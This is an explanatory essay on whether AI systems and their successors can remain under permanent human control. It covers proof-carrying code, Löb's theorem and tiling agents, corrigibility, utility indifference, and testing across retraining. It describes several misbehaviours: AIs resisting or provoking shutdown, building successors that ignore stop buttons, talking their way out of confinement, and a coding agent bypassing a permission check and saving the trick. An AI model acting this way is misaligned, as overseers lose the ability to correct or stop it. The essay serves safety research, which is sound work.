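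Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem covers less than Alfonseca and colleagues claim. The theorem applies only to a program's inputs and outputs, but containment may also depend on how the program computes. For example, a program could write a secret into its memory, erase it, and then behave exactly like a harmless program, but anyone watching the memory would learn the secret. Rice's theorem therefore leaves open whether containment in this sense is decidable. Fox still suspects that it is undecidable, partly because Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI over a text chat, talked his way out in three of five experiments. Those results are evidence that containment is hard, but not that it is undecidable.

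### A class of programs that people can check

A small example shows how restricting programs can make their safety decidable. Suppose a program controls the valve that fills a water tank. The level is a whole number from 0 to 10, and the tank overflows above 10. Every minute the program reads the level and opens or closes the valve. If the valve is open, the level rises by 1 or 2, depending on the pressure. If it is closed, the level falls by 1 unless the tank is empty. Each program is just a table listing "open" or "closed" for each of the 11 levels, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible programs.

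Checking a table means starting with an empty tank and listing every level that could come next, then every level that could follow those, until the list stops growing or includes an overflow. This takes at most 11 rounds. A table that opens the valve at levels 0 to 8 passes, because the water can never rise above 10. A table that also opens it at level 9 fails, because a rise of 2 from there overflows the tank. No table can run another program, so the halting problem never arises.

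Now suppose that an AI keeps replacing the table, and the checker has to approve each replacement. Checking a table only from an empty tank is no longer enough. A table that opens the valve only at level 9 is safe in an empty tank, where the water never rises, but it could cause an overflow if it took over at level 9. If the checker requires safety from every starting level, it approves exactly the 512 tables that close the valve at levels 9 and 10. The AI can then switch among those tables forever, even in an order nobody can predict, and the tank will not overflow.

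Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this sort of reply. They accept that engineers can use formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets a specification) for tasks such as train scheduling. But they argue that to help with problems such as epidemics and poverty, a superintelligence would need a general-purpose programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. No theorem supports this claim about usefulness. As with the tank, an unrestricted AI could propose actions while a restricted system carried them out. It is an open question how much this arrangement could do about an epidemic.

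Requiring programs to halt is a weaker restriction. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) recommends AI models that always halt, because people could then decide whether they are aligned, although the answer might be no. However, the range of inputs has to be limited too. Suppose a program takes a number n, runs another program T for n steps, and does harm if T has finished by then. It halts on every input, but it is harmless on all of them only if T never halts, which nobody can decide in general.

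Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle examine every state a given computer can reach. But the number of possible states for a computer with one gigabyte of memory is about 2.4 billion digits long. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, compares the problem to chess, which is finite but far too large for any machine to search completely. Practical checking therefore depends on designs simple enough to allow a short proof.

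### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's main result is about self-modification. Suppose a fixed rule turns each program into its successor, and turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under some further technical conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether its successor has the same safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem by treating "keeps its safety status under this rule" as a property of a program's behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

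This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which is about a test that has to work on all programs, including ones that are already unsafe. A developer who knows that the current system is safe faces an easier question, and in the paper's example the answer is trivial. In that example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the modification removes its outputs for every input except one. This makes every safe program unsafe, so a test that always predicts a loss of safety is never wrong about a safe program.

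A different example repairs the claim. Suppose a safe system contains the text of an arbitrary program T, and its successor runs T and then does harm. Predicting whether the successor is safe then means predicting whether T halts.

But developers can choose a rule under which a system adopts a successor only after a checker has verified a proof that the successor is safe, and otherwise stays as it is. A safe system then never turns into an unsafe one, so the theorem does not apply. The tank controller works this way, and its behaviour can keep changing forever. Such a system may have difficulty improving its own checker, because Löb's theorem, a result in logic, limits how far a formal system can prove that its own proofs are reliable. Gumbau Mezquita thinks that restricting self-modification in this way gives up some of the system's generality. That may be so, but permanent control doesn't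 require a system that can modify itself without restriction.

### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy argues from limits on human knowledge as well as from computability. He says people cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent system will do, even if they know its goals, because they would have to be as capable as the system to do so (unpredictability). They cannot get an explanation of its decisions that is both fully accurate and simple enough to understand (unexplainability). And they cannot be completely certain that a program or proof is correct, because whoever checks it may also make a mistake (unverifiability).

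Controlling an AI doesn't require complete knowledge of it. A beginner at chess cannot predict a strong program's moves but can predict that it will win. People can know that the tank won't overflow without knowing which table the AI will choose next. An explanation can leave out most of a system's reasoning and still show whether the system is copying itself to another computer, although people may not know in advance which parts of the reasoning matter.

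Unverifiability is the most serious of the three for permanent control because it might keep the hazard from falling. Ten independent checkers that each miss one fault in a hundred would all miss the same fault only once in 10²⁰ cases. But if the checkers share a blind spot, adding more of them does not help catch the faults it hides. A blind spot that nobody ever removed could hold the hazard above some fixed level, and control would then be certain to fail eventually. However, nobody has proved that such a blind spot must exist.

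Yampolskiy also argues that every kind of control has its own defect. An AI under explicit control may obey malicious or contradictory orders, like a car that stops in the middle of the highway when told to, while under delegated control people are no longer in charge. He concludes that people cannot have both control and safety, whether they keep control or hand it over. This is a good reason to worry about who gives the orders, but it does not show that people must lose the ability to correct an AI or shut it down, since a system could question a dangerous order and still accept being switched off.

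He places the burden of proof on the optimists. Nobody has proved that the control problem is solvable, and computer scientists usually check whether a problem can be solved before investing in it. He writes that people can at best hope for safer AI that is never completely safe, which he considers inadequate when humanity's existence is at stake.

However, a system can be safe even if nobody can guarantee that it is. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day without starting one. Anyone deciding whether to build a superintelligence could reasonably ask for stronger evidence of safety than people have for their phones. Yampolskiy's argument is therefore more convincing as a reason not to build one than as a proof that control would fail.

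### Landry and Ellen on machine evolution

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, whom Landry has mentored, argue that even well-designed AI would eventually make Earth uninhabitable for people. They call this process substrate-needs convergence and say it requires no hostile plan.

Their argument concerns machines that can maintain both themselves and the mines, chemical plants and chip factories that supply their parts, without people. Parts wear out, and the replacements vary in their hardware or in the code they have learned. Variants whose side effects happen to help them last or multiply become more common. Over time, the machines would change the planet to suit themselves, and conditions that suit machines can kill people. Making chips takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals, while human bodies need air, water and a narrow range of temperatures.

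Designers could build in a mechanism to correct this drift, but Landry and Ellen think it would fall behind. A control system has to sense an effect, model it and respond to it, so it can deal with only a tiny share of the effects machines have on their surroundings, while selection acts on all of them. Landry estimates that the process would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years.

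Whether correction can keep up with selection depends on their rates. Suppose the number of harmful variants would grow by 10% per generation without intervention, and inspectors remove a fraction c of them each generation. Their number is then multiplied by 1.1 × (1 − c) each generation, so it shrinks if inspectors remove more than about 9%. If they remove half, and one new harmful variant appears in each generation, the expected number settles at about two. But if inspectors cannot recognise a harmful variant, its numbers double roughly every seven generations. Competition between developers could make this worse by rewarding those who inspect least.

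The argument therefore depends on a type of harm that keeps growing and that nobody detects in time. The number of effects a machine has does not establish that such a harm exists. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking every molecule of air, and people could monitor oxygen, temperature and toxins without tracing every cause. Landry and Ellen could answer that machines that no longer depend on people might be impossible to stop once the readings changed. That is plausible, but people would already have lost control by then, and evolution would explain only what happened afterwards.

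Computers can also suppress copying errors far better than living things can. A 256-bit checksum, a short code calculated from a program's text, would miss a random change only about once in 10⁷⁷ cases. Ellen's argument about learning is stronger, because a learning system changes its own code by design, and the original safeguards may not cover those changes. Somebody would have to check each change, so the outcome again depends on how well people can verify new systems.

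In an online exchange with Ellen, one critic gave India's sacred cows as an example of an intelligent species refraining for generations from eating animals it could have used for meat. Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, a short time in evolutionary terms, and that cows need much the same environment as people. The critic thought Landry and Ellen had shown at most that control is impossible in practice, not that it is logically impossible. Ellen answered that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development.

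### Proof-carrying AI

Some researchers want to use mathematical proof to control AI more capable than people. Proofs can be extremely hard to find but are easy to check, so a simple program that people trust can check the work of an AI they neither trust nor understand. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of a checker for the Metamath proof system that is only 300 lines long. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must be a general AI too, and so needs its own supervisor. A proof checker avoids this regress by making the AI supply the proof.

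Tegmark and Omohundro propose that people specify what software must and must not do, with AI helping to make the specification complete. AI would then write the software and a proof that it meets the specification. Software paired with such a proof is called proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in the 1990s for much simpler properties. AI would not be allowed to write the program that checks the proof, and computer chips would run only software whose proof passes.

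The chips matter because a proof about one program doesn't cover altered copies of it. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that global control is impossible because anybody could take a verified AI, strip out its safety features and distribute the result. That works only if some hardware will run the altered copy. Tegmark and Omohundro would have other equipment require a proof of safety too. A terrorist trying to release an engineered virus would then need such a proof to operate the design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones.

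Neural networks would do the learning, and AI would then convert what they had learned into ordinary code. People would generally deploy this code rather than a neural network, because the inner workings of networks such as language models are too messy to verify easily. The conversion may be the hardest step, because a person or an AI would have to work out what a large network has learned.

Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety the only path to controllable AI. They argue that if no proof of a system's safety exists, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way. On a finite computer, a safe system does always have a proof, even if it is only a list of every state the system can reach. But that proof may be far too long for anyone to find or check, so the lack of a known proof does not mean that an attack exists.

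*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a broader family of such methods. Each has a world model of how the AI and its environment affect each other, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of the AI violating the specification. A first mover with a fixed risk budget would need something like this so that it could require a lower limit for each new generation of AI.

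### When the model is wrong

The tank controller's safety proof assumes that water enters only through the valve and that the sensor reads correctly. If either assumption is false, the tank can overflow even though every step of the proof is correct. Heavy rain can overflow the tank with the valve closed if it adds water faster than it drains. If the sensor sticks at a level where the table opens the valve, the valve stays open until the tank overflows. Proofs about software also depend on assumptions about hardware. They normally assume that memory keeps whatever a program stores there, but in 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip could change the data in neighbouring rows.

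Designers can allow for some of these dangers with a pessimistic model, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend overestimating possible effects where feasible. If the tank's model allows for up to one unit of rain a minute, a safe table must also close the valve at level 8. The number of approved tables then falls from 512 to 256, which leaves the AI fewer options. The extra caution also covers only the dangers that somebody thought of.

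Tegmark and Omohundro accept that their scheme needs precise models of the hardware and what an attacker could do, and they list tamper detection and provably valid sensors among the problems still to solve. The scheme also needs formal specifications. It is fairly easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but much harder to specify that an AI must not drive humanity extinct.

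Over many generations, errors in the model that the proofs rely on can matter more than the strength of the proofs. Suppose proofs limit the chance of losing control to one in a million per generation if the model is right, but each generation has a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model omits something fatal to control. Control then has only about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 generations, and stronger proofs would barely change that. People would have to keep improving the model as the AI it describes gained more ways to affect the world.

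AI made the proof-finding part of this plan much more realistic in 2026, when it produced machine-checked proofs of results that mathematicians had long failed to prove. Three years earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro cited a system that proved 82.6% of the theorems in the Metamath library, and they predicted that a revolution was near. By then, people had built seL4, a small operating-system core, and proved its properties, but only with enormous effort. AI could greatly reduce the effort such work takes, and people can accept the resulting proofs without trusting the system that found them.

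But a mathematician starts with exact axioms and an exact statement to prove. To prove that an AI acting in the world is safe, somebody must first define harm and describe how the world responds to the AI's actions, and a proof checker cannot detect a mistake in either. Better reasoning will help engineers find what the definition and description leave out, but it will also help an AI that is looking for omissions to exploit.

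## Designing an AI whose successors stay under control

The water-tank controller can keep changing safely forever because the same checker approves every change. An AI that kept improving would eventually need a better checker too, and would have to judge whether the new checker was as reliable as the old one. Control would then depend on one AI's judgement of another AI that may be more capable than itself.

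Standard theories of rational choice give little help in designing an AI whose successors stay under control. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that these theories treat a decision-maker as separate from its environment and able to model that environment in every detail. A real AI is part of the world, and its model of the world has to fit inside the AI. It has no room for a complete model of a successor larger than itself, so it cannot foresee each of the successor's choices.

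An AI that designs a smarter successor has to establish that all of the successor's choices will meet some standard without knowing what those choices will be. Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge, a novelist who found he could not write a convincing story about a superhumanly intelligent character.

### Control as an induction

Even if an AI builds only successors that people can control, those successors might build ones that people cannot. Let K₀ be the property that people can correct a system and shut it down. A system has K₁ if it has K₀ and approves only successors that have K₀. It has K₂ if it has K₀ and approves only successors that have K₁, and so on. If the first system has K₅, people can control it and the next five generations, but nothing constrains the generation after that.

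For control to last forever, the property has to refer to itself. A system has K if people can correct it and shut it down, and if it approves a successor only when that successor also has K. The argument for permanent control is then a mathematical induction:

- Base case: the first system has K.
- Step: if a system has K, then every successor it approves has K.

Suppose also that no system can be deployed without its predecessor's approval. If the first system has K, then the second has it too, and so does every later system. People would only have to check the first system, which is the least capable, and prove once that whenever a system has K, its successor does too.

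A system that rejects every successor meets this definition trivially. The hard part is designing one that has K and can still approve a successor more capable than itself.

Testing alone is unlikely to be reliable enough for the step. If an AI modifies itself a billion times, and each modification has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying K, about 1,000 modifications will destroy it on average. Early research on the problem therefore looked for proofs.

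### Löb's theorem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the step from an AI to its successor in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it can approve successors that use the same standard it does, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Their agent reasons in a formal theory T, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for basic arithmetic. It takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. Now it considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. It would like to argue as follows:

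1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The second line looks harmless, but T cannot prove it in general. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ itself. In other words, T can vouch for its own proof of a statement only when it can already prove that statement. The proof is short:

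1. There is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Kurt Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences guarantees this.
2. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is mechanical. Combining the two, T proves φ.
3. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
4. By assumption, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". It therefore proves "if T proves L, then φ".
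5. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By the reasoning in step 2, T proves φ.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, the theorem shows that a consistent T cannot prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". So T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

If φ is "this action of the successor is safe", the agent can rely on the successor's proof only if T already proves that the action is safe. To prove each of the successor's possible actions safe, the agent would have to do the successor's thinking in advance, which is impossible if the successor is much more capable. The entry *tiling agents* on an AI safety wiki calls this failure of trust the Löbian obstacle.

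An agent facing this obstacle cannot approve even an exact copy of itself, so it is stuck but not dangerous. The danger would come from developers who grew tired of waiting and approved successors without the proof.

### Weaker theories run out

An agent can use a stronger theory to justify trusting a successor that reasons in a weaker one. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₈. The tenth successor reasons in T₀ and cannot approve a successor by this method. Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor, although the purpose was to build better ones.

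Starting at a higher level delays the end of the chain of successors but doesn't prevent it. A theory called T_ω combines all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, so an agent that uses it can approve a successor at any numbered level, such as T₁₀₀₀ or T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀. The agent need not fix the number of generations in advance, but once it picks a level, that level limits how many can follow. Logicians have defined levels far above T_ω, but every descending sequence through them is also finite.

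Herreshoff found an artificial infinite sequence of theories, nicknamed the waterfall, in which each theory proves that the next can be trusted. Agents that use it are vulnerable to the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must ensure that somebody eventually presses a button. It can prove that its successor will ensure this, so it leaves the button alone. The successor reasons the same way about its own successor, and nobody ever presses the button. An AI that left a safety repair to its successor could fail the same way.

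Today's AI systems do not choose actions by proving theorems from fixed axioms, so the obstacle does not apply to them directly. Designers could also avoid it by keeping T and its checker fixed, as in the water-tank example. T cannot prove that its own proofs are trustworthy, so the design would rely on people who already trust T. The successors could become far better at finding proofs, but they could never take an action whose safety T cannot prove. Whether people need to solve the Löbian problem depends on how much a system could do while T and its checker stay fixed.

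### Three partial solutions

One solution, parametric polymorphism, lets an agent use the same theory as its successor, but with a slightly weaker form of trust. The theory contains a symbol κ (kappa), which stands for an unspecified whole number. If the theory proves a statement about κ, an extra axiom lets the agent conclude that the statement holds for κ − 1, provided that κ is above zero.

Suppose each AI acts only if it can prove that people will keep control for κ generations. When it considers a successor that follows the same rule, it can conclude that control will last for κ − 1 generations after its own. It checks its own generation directly, which brings the total back to κ. The successor can do the same, so the theory the AIs use for their proofs never gets weaker.

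A mathematician outside the system can show that the axioms are true for every value of κ, and hence that control lasts for any number of generations, but the AI cannot prove this itself. The method also works only for guarantees that people can count in steps, such as "nothing goes wrong for κ generations", and it still requires certain proof, which is rarely available for claims about the real world.

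Probabilistic reflection uses probability instead of proof. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system of probabilities can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be right to within any margin above zero, though never exactly. The margin avoids the contradiction that would otherwise arise from a sentence such as "this sentence has a probability below one half". If the system had exact access to the sentence's probability, it could determine whether the sentence was true, and would then have to change the probability. If the probability is exactly one half and the system has only approximate access to it, the system can remain uncertain whether it is below one half.

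This removes the logical barrier to an agent describing its own beliefs, but the proof shows only that suitable probabilities exist. It gives no procedure for computing them, so nobody can build an AI that uses them as they stand.

Logical induction, a procedure that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market and sets them so that no trading strategy that can be computed quickly can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. A system that uses it learns to trust its own later estimates, which is close to what an AI needs when it judges an improved version of itself.

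Logical induction's guarantees hold only in the long run. Before then, its beliefs may be badly wrong for an unknown length of time, and a single early mistake about a successor could be irreversible. It is also a theory of what to believe, so it does not settle which successor to build. *Tiling agents* lists a 2018 post titled *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard* among later research.

A complete solution to tiling would preserve whatever goal the first system had, including any mistakes in it. Permanent control therefore also depends on choosing a property to preserve that allows later correction.

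### Why utility indifference does not reach successors

Corrigibility is the most thoroughly studied candidate for that property. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) require a corrigible AI to tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, not to manipulate or deceive its programmers, and to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other systems, so it may create new agents only if they are corrigible too. This requirement makes corrigibility a version of K.

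Soares and colleagues studied a simplified case in which an AI has a shutdown button. The AI acts, people decide whether to press the button, and the AI acts again. It is rewarded for normal operation if they don't press the button and for shutting down if they do. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the AI gains by preventing people from pressing the button, and if it is too high, the AI gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

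Utility indifference, an idea from the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the AI's reward so that it expects to do equally well whether or not it is shut down. The AI then has no reason to spend resources on changing the chance of shutdown, but it also has no reason to spend them on making its successors obey the shutdown button.

Suppose an AI is writing software for a fleet of construction machines. It can make the machines stop when somebody presses a stop button, or make them ignore the button and work slightly better.

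| | Machines that obey the button | Machines that ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses the button | 100 | 101 |
| Value if somebody presses it | 0 | −1,000 |
| Adjustment if somebody presses it | +100 | +1,101 |
| Total if somebody presses it | 100 | 101 |

The adjustment fully compensates the AI for the disaster that follows when the machines fail to stop, so before anyone presses the button, the AI behaves exactly as if nobody ever will. It therefore prefers the machines that ignore the button, for a gain of one point. Soares and colleagues prove that the same thing happens no matter how small the gain or how large the disaster.

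*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes how such a gain could arise. The paper studies cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an AI learns what people want by observing them. A shutdown button takes up physical parts or computing resources, and the AI may find a slightly better use for them. One version of utility indifference would then give it no reason to keep the button.

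A penalty for building uncontrollable successors would not reliably prevent an AI from building them. Soares and colleagues argue that an AI with something to gain would look for ways to get it that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. If the AI were instead required to preserve shutdown above all else, it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They see a conflict between asking an AI to pass on its shutdown behaviour and asking it to otherwise pursue its normal goal, since any effort spent on shutdown takes away from that goal. They leave open how much effort the AI should spend on shutdown.

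### Later designs for corrigible successors

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) relies on an AI's incentive to protect its own reward function. If that function includes the shutdown behaviour, the AI will have an incentive to give any successor the same function, including that behaviour. For helpers that work on smaller tasks, Holtman argues that any likely general AI would have its own reasons not to build one it could not stop, and adds further safeguards in case those reasons fail. The incentive to protect the reward function would also pass on any errors in it, and people would have to rely on the shutdown button to deal with them.

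A design called causal indifference removes the AI's incentive to influence the shutdown instruction but keeps its incentive to be ready for one. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, find that it improves on utility indifference by discouraging the AI from building incorrigible subagents. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) instead proposes a goal that scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected any update. An AI with this goal loses nothing by accepting an update and is also discouraged from deliberately modifying itself. Tests in simple grid worlds and on language models produced corrigible behaviour. However, the language models received the goal only in their prompt, so the results are weak evidence about a goal built into a model by training, and even weaker evidence about one that a model would build into its successor.

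The most ambitious recent design comes from Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. It gives an AI five separate objectives in strict order of priority:

1. Wait for human approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the assigned task.

The weights are far enough apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for violating any of the other four. This prevents what happened in the construction example, where one extra point of performance outweighed the shutdown behaviour.

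Nayebi proves that, under the model's assumptions, an AI that follows these objectives meets all the requirements of Soares and colleagues. It can do so even if it learned the objectives slightly wrong and plans slightly badly. But the proof assumes that new AIs inherit the objectives instead of deriving this. In the model, an AI creates another AI through an action called "spawn", which Nayebi defines as giving the new AI an exact copy of the five objectives. This works if "spawn" is the only way to create a new AI. A capable AI might instead write a program, train a model for somebody else or persuade a person to build something, and the proof does not show that it would treat these as spawning.

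The guarantee also covers only a limited number of rounds, where a round is one decision by the AI. Nayebi's upper limit on the chance of failure contains a factor that grows with the number of rounds. If the AI values each round at 99% of the one before, that factor is about 170 for 100 rounds and about 2.3 million for 1,000. To keep the same limit for 1,000 rounds as for 100, designers would have to make the AI's errors about 13,000 times smaller. The true risk may be far below the limit, but over an endless series of rounds the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

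Nayebi shows that no general test can determine whether an AI altered by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility, but checking it over a fixed number of steps is feasible. The proof uses the same kind of argument that ruled out a perfect harm-checker. Nayebi describes the framework as a guide to what developers should measure rather than a ready solution for current language models.

### Christiano's basin of attraction

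Christiano argued in 2017 that an AI does not have to be perfectly corrigible at first, because an approximately corrigible AI would help people correct it. In his view, an AI that has absorbed a slightly distorted version of people's values will pass the distortion on, and its successors may distort the values further. A corrigible AI instead tries to build successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it understands those preferences imperfectly, it knows that the overseer would want a successor to understand them better.

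He compares the first situation to walking along a balance beam and the second to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes guide a walker back. Researchers call the region from which an AI would return a "basin of attraction". If this is right, the induction step can tolerate errors, and nobody has to formalise corrigibility exactly.

In a simple model, each generation of AI adds one unit of error and removes 20% of the error it inherits. Suppose an AI remains corrigible with up to ten units of error. The total approaches five units but never exceeds it, so control lasts forever. Without the correction, the total would pass ten units in the eleventh generation.

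But an occasional change might add 20 units at once and push an AI out of the basin. Christiano acknowledges that some errors would do this and hopes to design AI systems that rarely make them. Permanent control would also require such errors to become rarer quickly enough over the generations, and the argument so far doesn't show that they would.

Errors in the part of a system that accepts corrections are also harder to fix than other errors, because they can block the repair. A phone can download a repair for a faulty camera program, but not for a broken update program. Yudkowsky has a related worry about an AI that has merely learned corrigibility from examples. It might behave well while it is less capable than people, then reconsider the principle when it is more intelligent and reach an extreme conclusion. Christiano expects training to shape how the AI reasons, so that corrigibility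 would not be a principle for it to reconsider.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Jeremy Gillen, 2025) argues that AI developers will run out of visible flaws to fix before they have fixed the important ones. It compares them to engineers designing a new kind of cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but who can test it only on a lake. Once the engineers have stopped the leaks and balanced the load, which they will do soon, more tests on the lake reveal little, and they need a theory of storms, salt and metal fatigue.

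Developers test an AI while it has little power and has not thought much about its own goals. Later it may run large research projects, redesign parts of itself and consider options that were previously out of reach. Gillen thinks its goals could change as a result, much as a person can discover a new ambition when it first becomes achievable. Training against bad behaviour may also stop the behaviour without removing its cause, so developers lose the evidence that something is wrong.

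A corrigible AI could help by reporting its own flaws, but Gillen thinks it would mostly be guessing about its future self, just as the developers are. He grants that better tools for inspecting AI systems, and slower training with tests along the way, would improve the odds somewhat, but he still considers this path "near guaranteed to fail". He reached that estimate by imagining many flaws that could pass every test and judging roughly how likely they are, a method he admits can exaggerate the risk. Max Harms, who had proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal and had relied on the idea of a basin, has since accepted much of Gillen's criticism. Harms adds that a small change to a neural network can greatly change its corrigibility, and that a nearly corrigible AI might need an entirely different architecture to become fully corrigible.

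The disagreement is partly empirical. Experiments that retrain models repeatedly can test whether small flaws shrink or grow, but they would reveal less about the flaws that concern Gillen most, because those appear only under conditions that developers cannot yet create.

### Armstrong's chain of AIs

Stuart Armstrong had proposed another way to extend human trust in his 2007 essay *Chaining God*. According to *AGI Chaining*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry, people would start with an AI simple enough for them to understand and trust. That AI would verify a somewhat more advanced one, which would verify the next, until the chain reached an AI far beyond human understanding. If any AI in the chain were declared untrustworthy, by itself or by anyone else, the chain would collect diagnostic information and start over.

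No AI may be too advanced for its predecessor to understand. This keeps the gap between successive AIs small, whereas a person judging the last AI directly would face the whole gap, but it also slows progress. *AGI Chaining* reports that Armstrong considered the method very conservative and unlikely to produce anywhere near the best possible future, partly because the chain would learn only from present human values. He also listed several ways it might never work.

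Restarts could slow the process further. If each link has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, a chain of 20 links has only a 36% chance of reaching the end without one, and people would need almost three attempts on average. Missed faults are more serious than false alarms, because if the chance of approving an untrustworthy AI stays the same at every link, a chain that keeps growing will eventually contain one. Starting again also requires the newest AI to accept being switched off, so every AI in the chain needs corrigibility as well as good judgement.

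Armstrong's method relies on an AI's understanding of its successor rather than on proof, as tiling agents do. This avoids the Löbian obstacle, because an AI may reasonably trust a successor without being able to prove that everything the successor concludes is true. But the central step remains informal, because nobody has specified what an AI would have to understand about its successor to be sure that the successor will judge the next one equally well.

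### A guarantee that each system demands of the next

Patell and Guest apply the induction to relations between states. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Promises might not be enough, since a country with overwhelming power could break them with few consequences. One of their more speculative ideas is to build AI systems that cannot help with such an attack, or that refuse to help even when their operators ask.

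A system that refused to attack might still help build a successor that would agree to attack. Patell and Guest propose a possible solution, in which a system helps with AI development only in ways that preserve the guarantee. System n would refuse to help create system n + 1 unless n + 1 included the same guarantee, and n + 1 would then apply the same condition to n + 2.

They expect this to be extremely difficult. Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse a given kind of request, and making the refusal persist over many generations would presumably be harder. Rival states would also need to verify that all known systems had the guarantee and that no secret systems existed. And if people, or an AI without the guarantee, could build system n + 1 without system n's help, system n's refusal would not stop them.

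Success would also create dangers. Many researchers think that people must be able to change an AI's goals to correct accidents, and Patell and Guest warn that their mechanism would probably suppress that ability by design. The same technology could also permanently lock in malicious or badly chosen principles.

Corrigibility is safer to guarantee, because people could still correct mistakes in the AI's other goals. But it would not reassure a rival state, because a fully corrigible American AI would let the American government remove the AI's promise never to attack. To bind the government, the promise has to be one the government cannot change. An international court could hold the power to change it instead, if both sides trusted the court.

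A guarantee of corrigibility must also specify who may make the corrections, and each system would pass that rule on to the next. Unless someone can change the rule, the people who first wrote it keep their authority permanently. But whoever gains the power to change it, by election or by theft, gains control of every later generation.

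## Testing whether safety survives repeated retraining

Christiano and Gillen disagree over whether flaws shrink from one AI to the next. Researchers can investigate part of this disagreement by retraining a model many times and testing its safety as they go. Most such experiments measure how often the model refuses harmful requests. Refusing requests is different from accepting correction or shutdown, but it is easy to measure, and if retraining erodes one result of safety training, it may erode others.

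### What a test has to measure

Suppose a company trains a model on coding problems, uses it to produce training data for the next model, and repeats this ten times. To find out whether safety carries over, the company has to test all ten models for the same property, with the same questions and the same judge. If the judge changes, a better score may only mean that the new judge is more lenient. The company also needs a control, which could be a second series of models trained on the same problems but always using data produced by the original model. Any difference between the two series would then come from training each model on data from the previous one.

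The training should also be the kind that developers do anyway to make models more capable. Training a model to misbehave shows that people can undo safety training, but not whether ordinary training gradually weakens it by accident.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls for testing each version of a system, each update, the whole series of updates, and every model or tool that descends from an earlier one. In its example, a coding agent finds a way around a permission check. If the agent keeps no record of the trick, the failure ends there. But the agent might save it as a reusable skill and get a high score for finishing the task. If another model then trains on the agent's work, the trick can survive even after somebody deletes the original record.

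Choosing between updates can itself add risk. Suppose a system proposes two updates, one that leads to harmful actions in 10% of cases and one that does so in 30%. If the selection process always picks the more harmful update because it scores higher on the task, the risk is 30%, which is 10 percentage points above the average of the two proposals. Developers can calculate this difference only if they keep and test the rejected updates.

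Gong and colleagues list six kinds of risk that can carry over from one version to the next:

- Intent drift: the system's priorities move away from its intended goals. A research agent might start to favour publishable findings over replication.
- Error accumulation: later updates build on earlier mistakes.
- Experience contamination: false or malicious information enters the material that the system reuses, such as a false memory of having permission.
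- Safety erosion: a protection that used to work weakens while performance improves.
- Evaluator drift and biased selection: the standard for judging updates changes, or a fixed standard keeps favouring unsafe ones.
- Inheritance and spread: unsafe tendencies pass to successors or to other systems.

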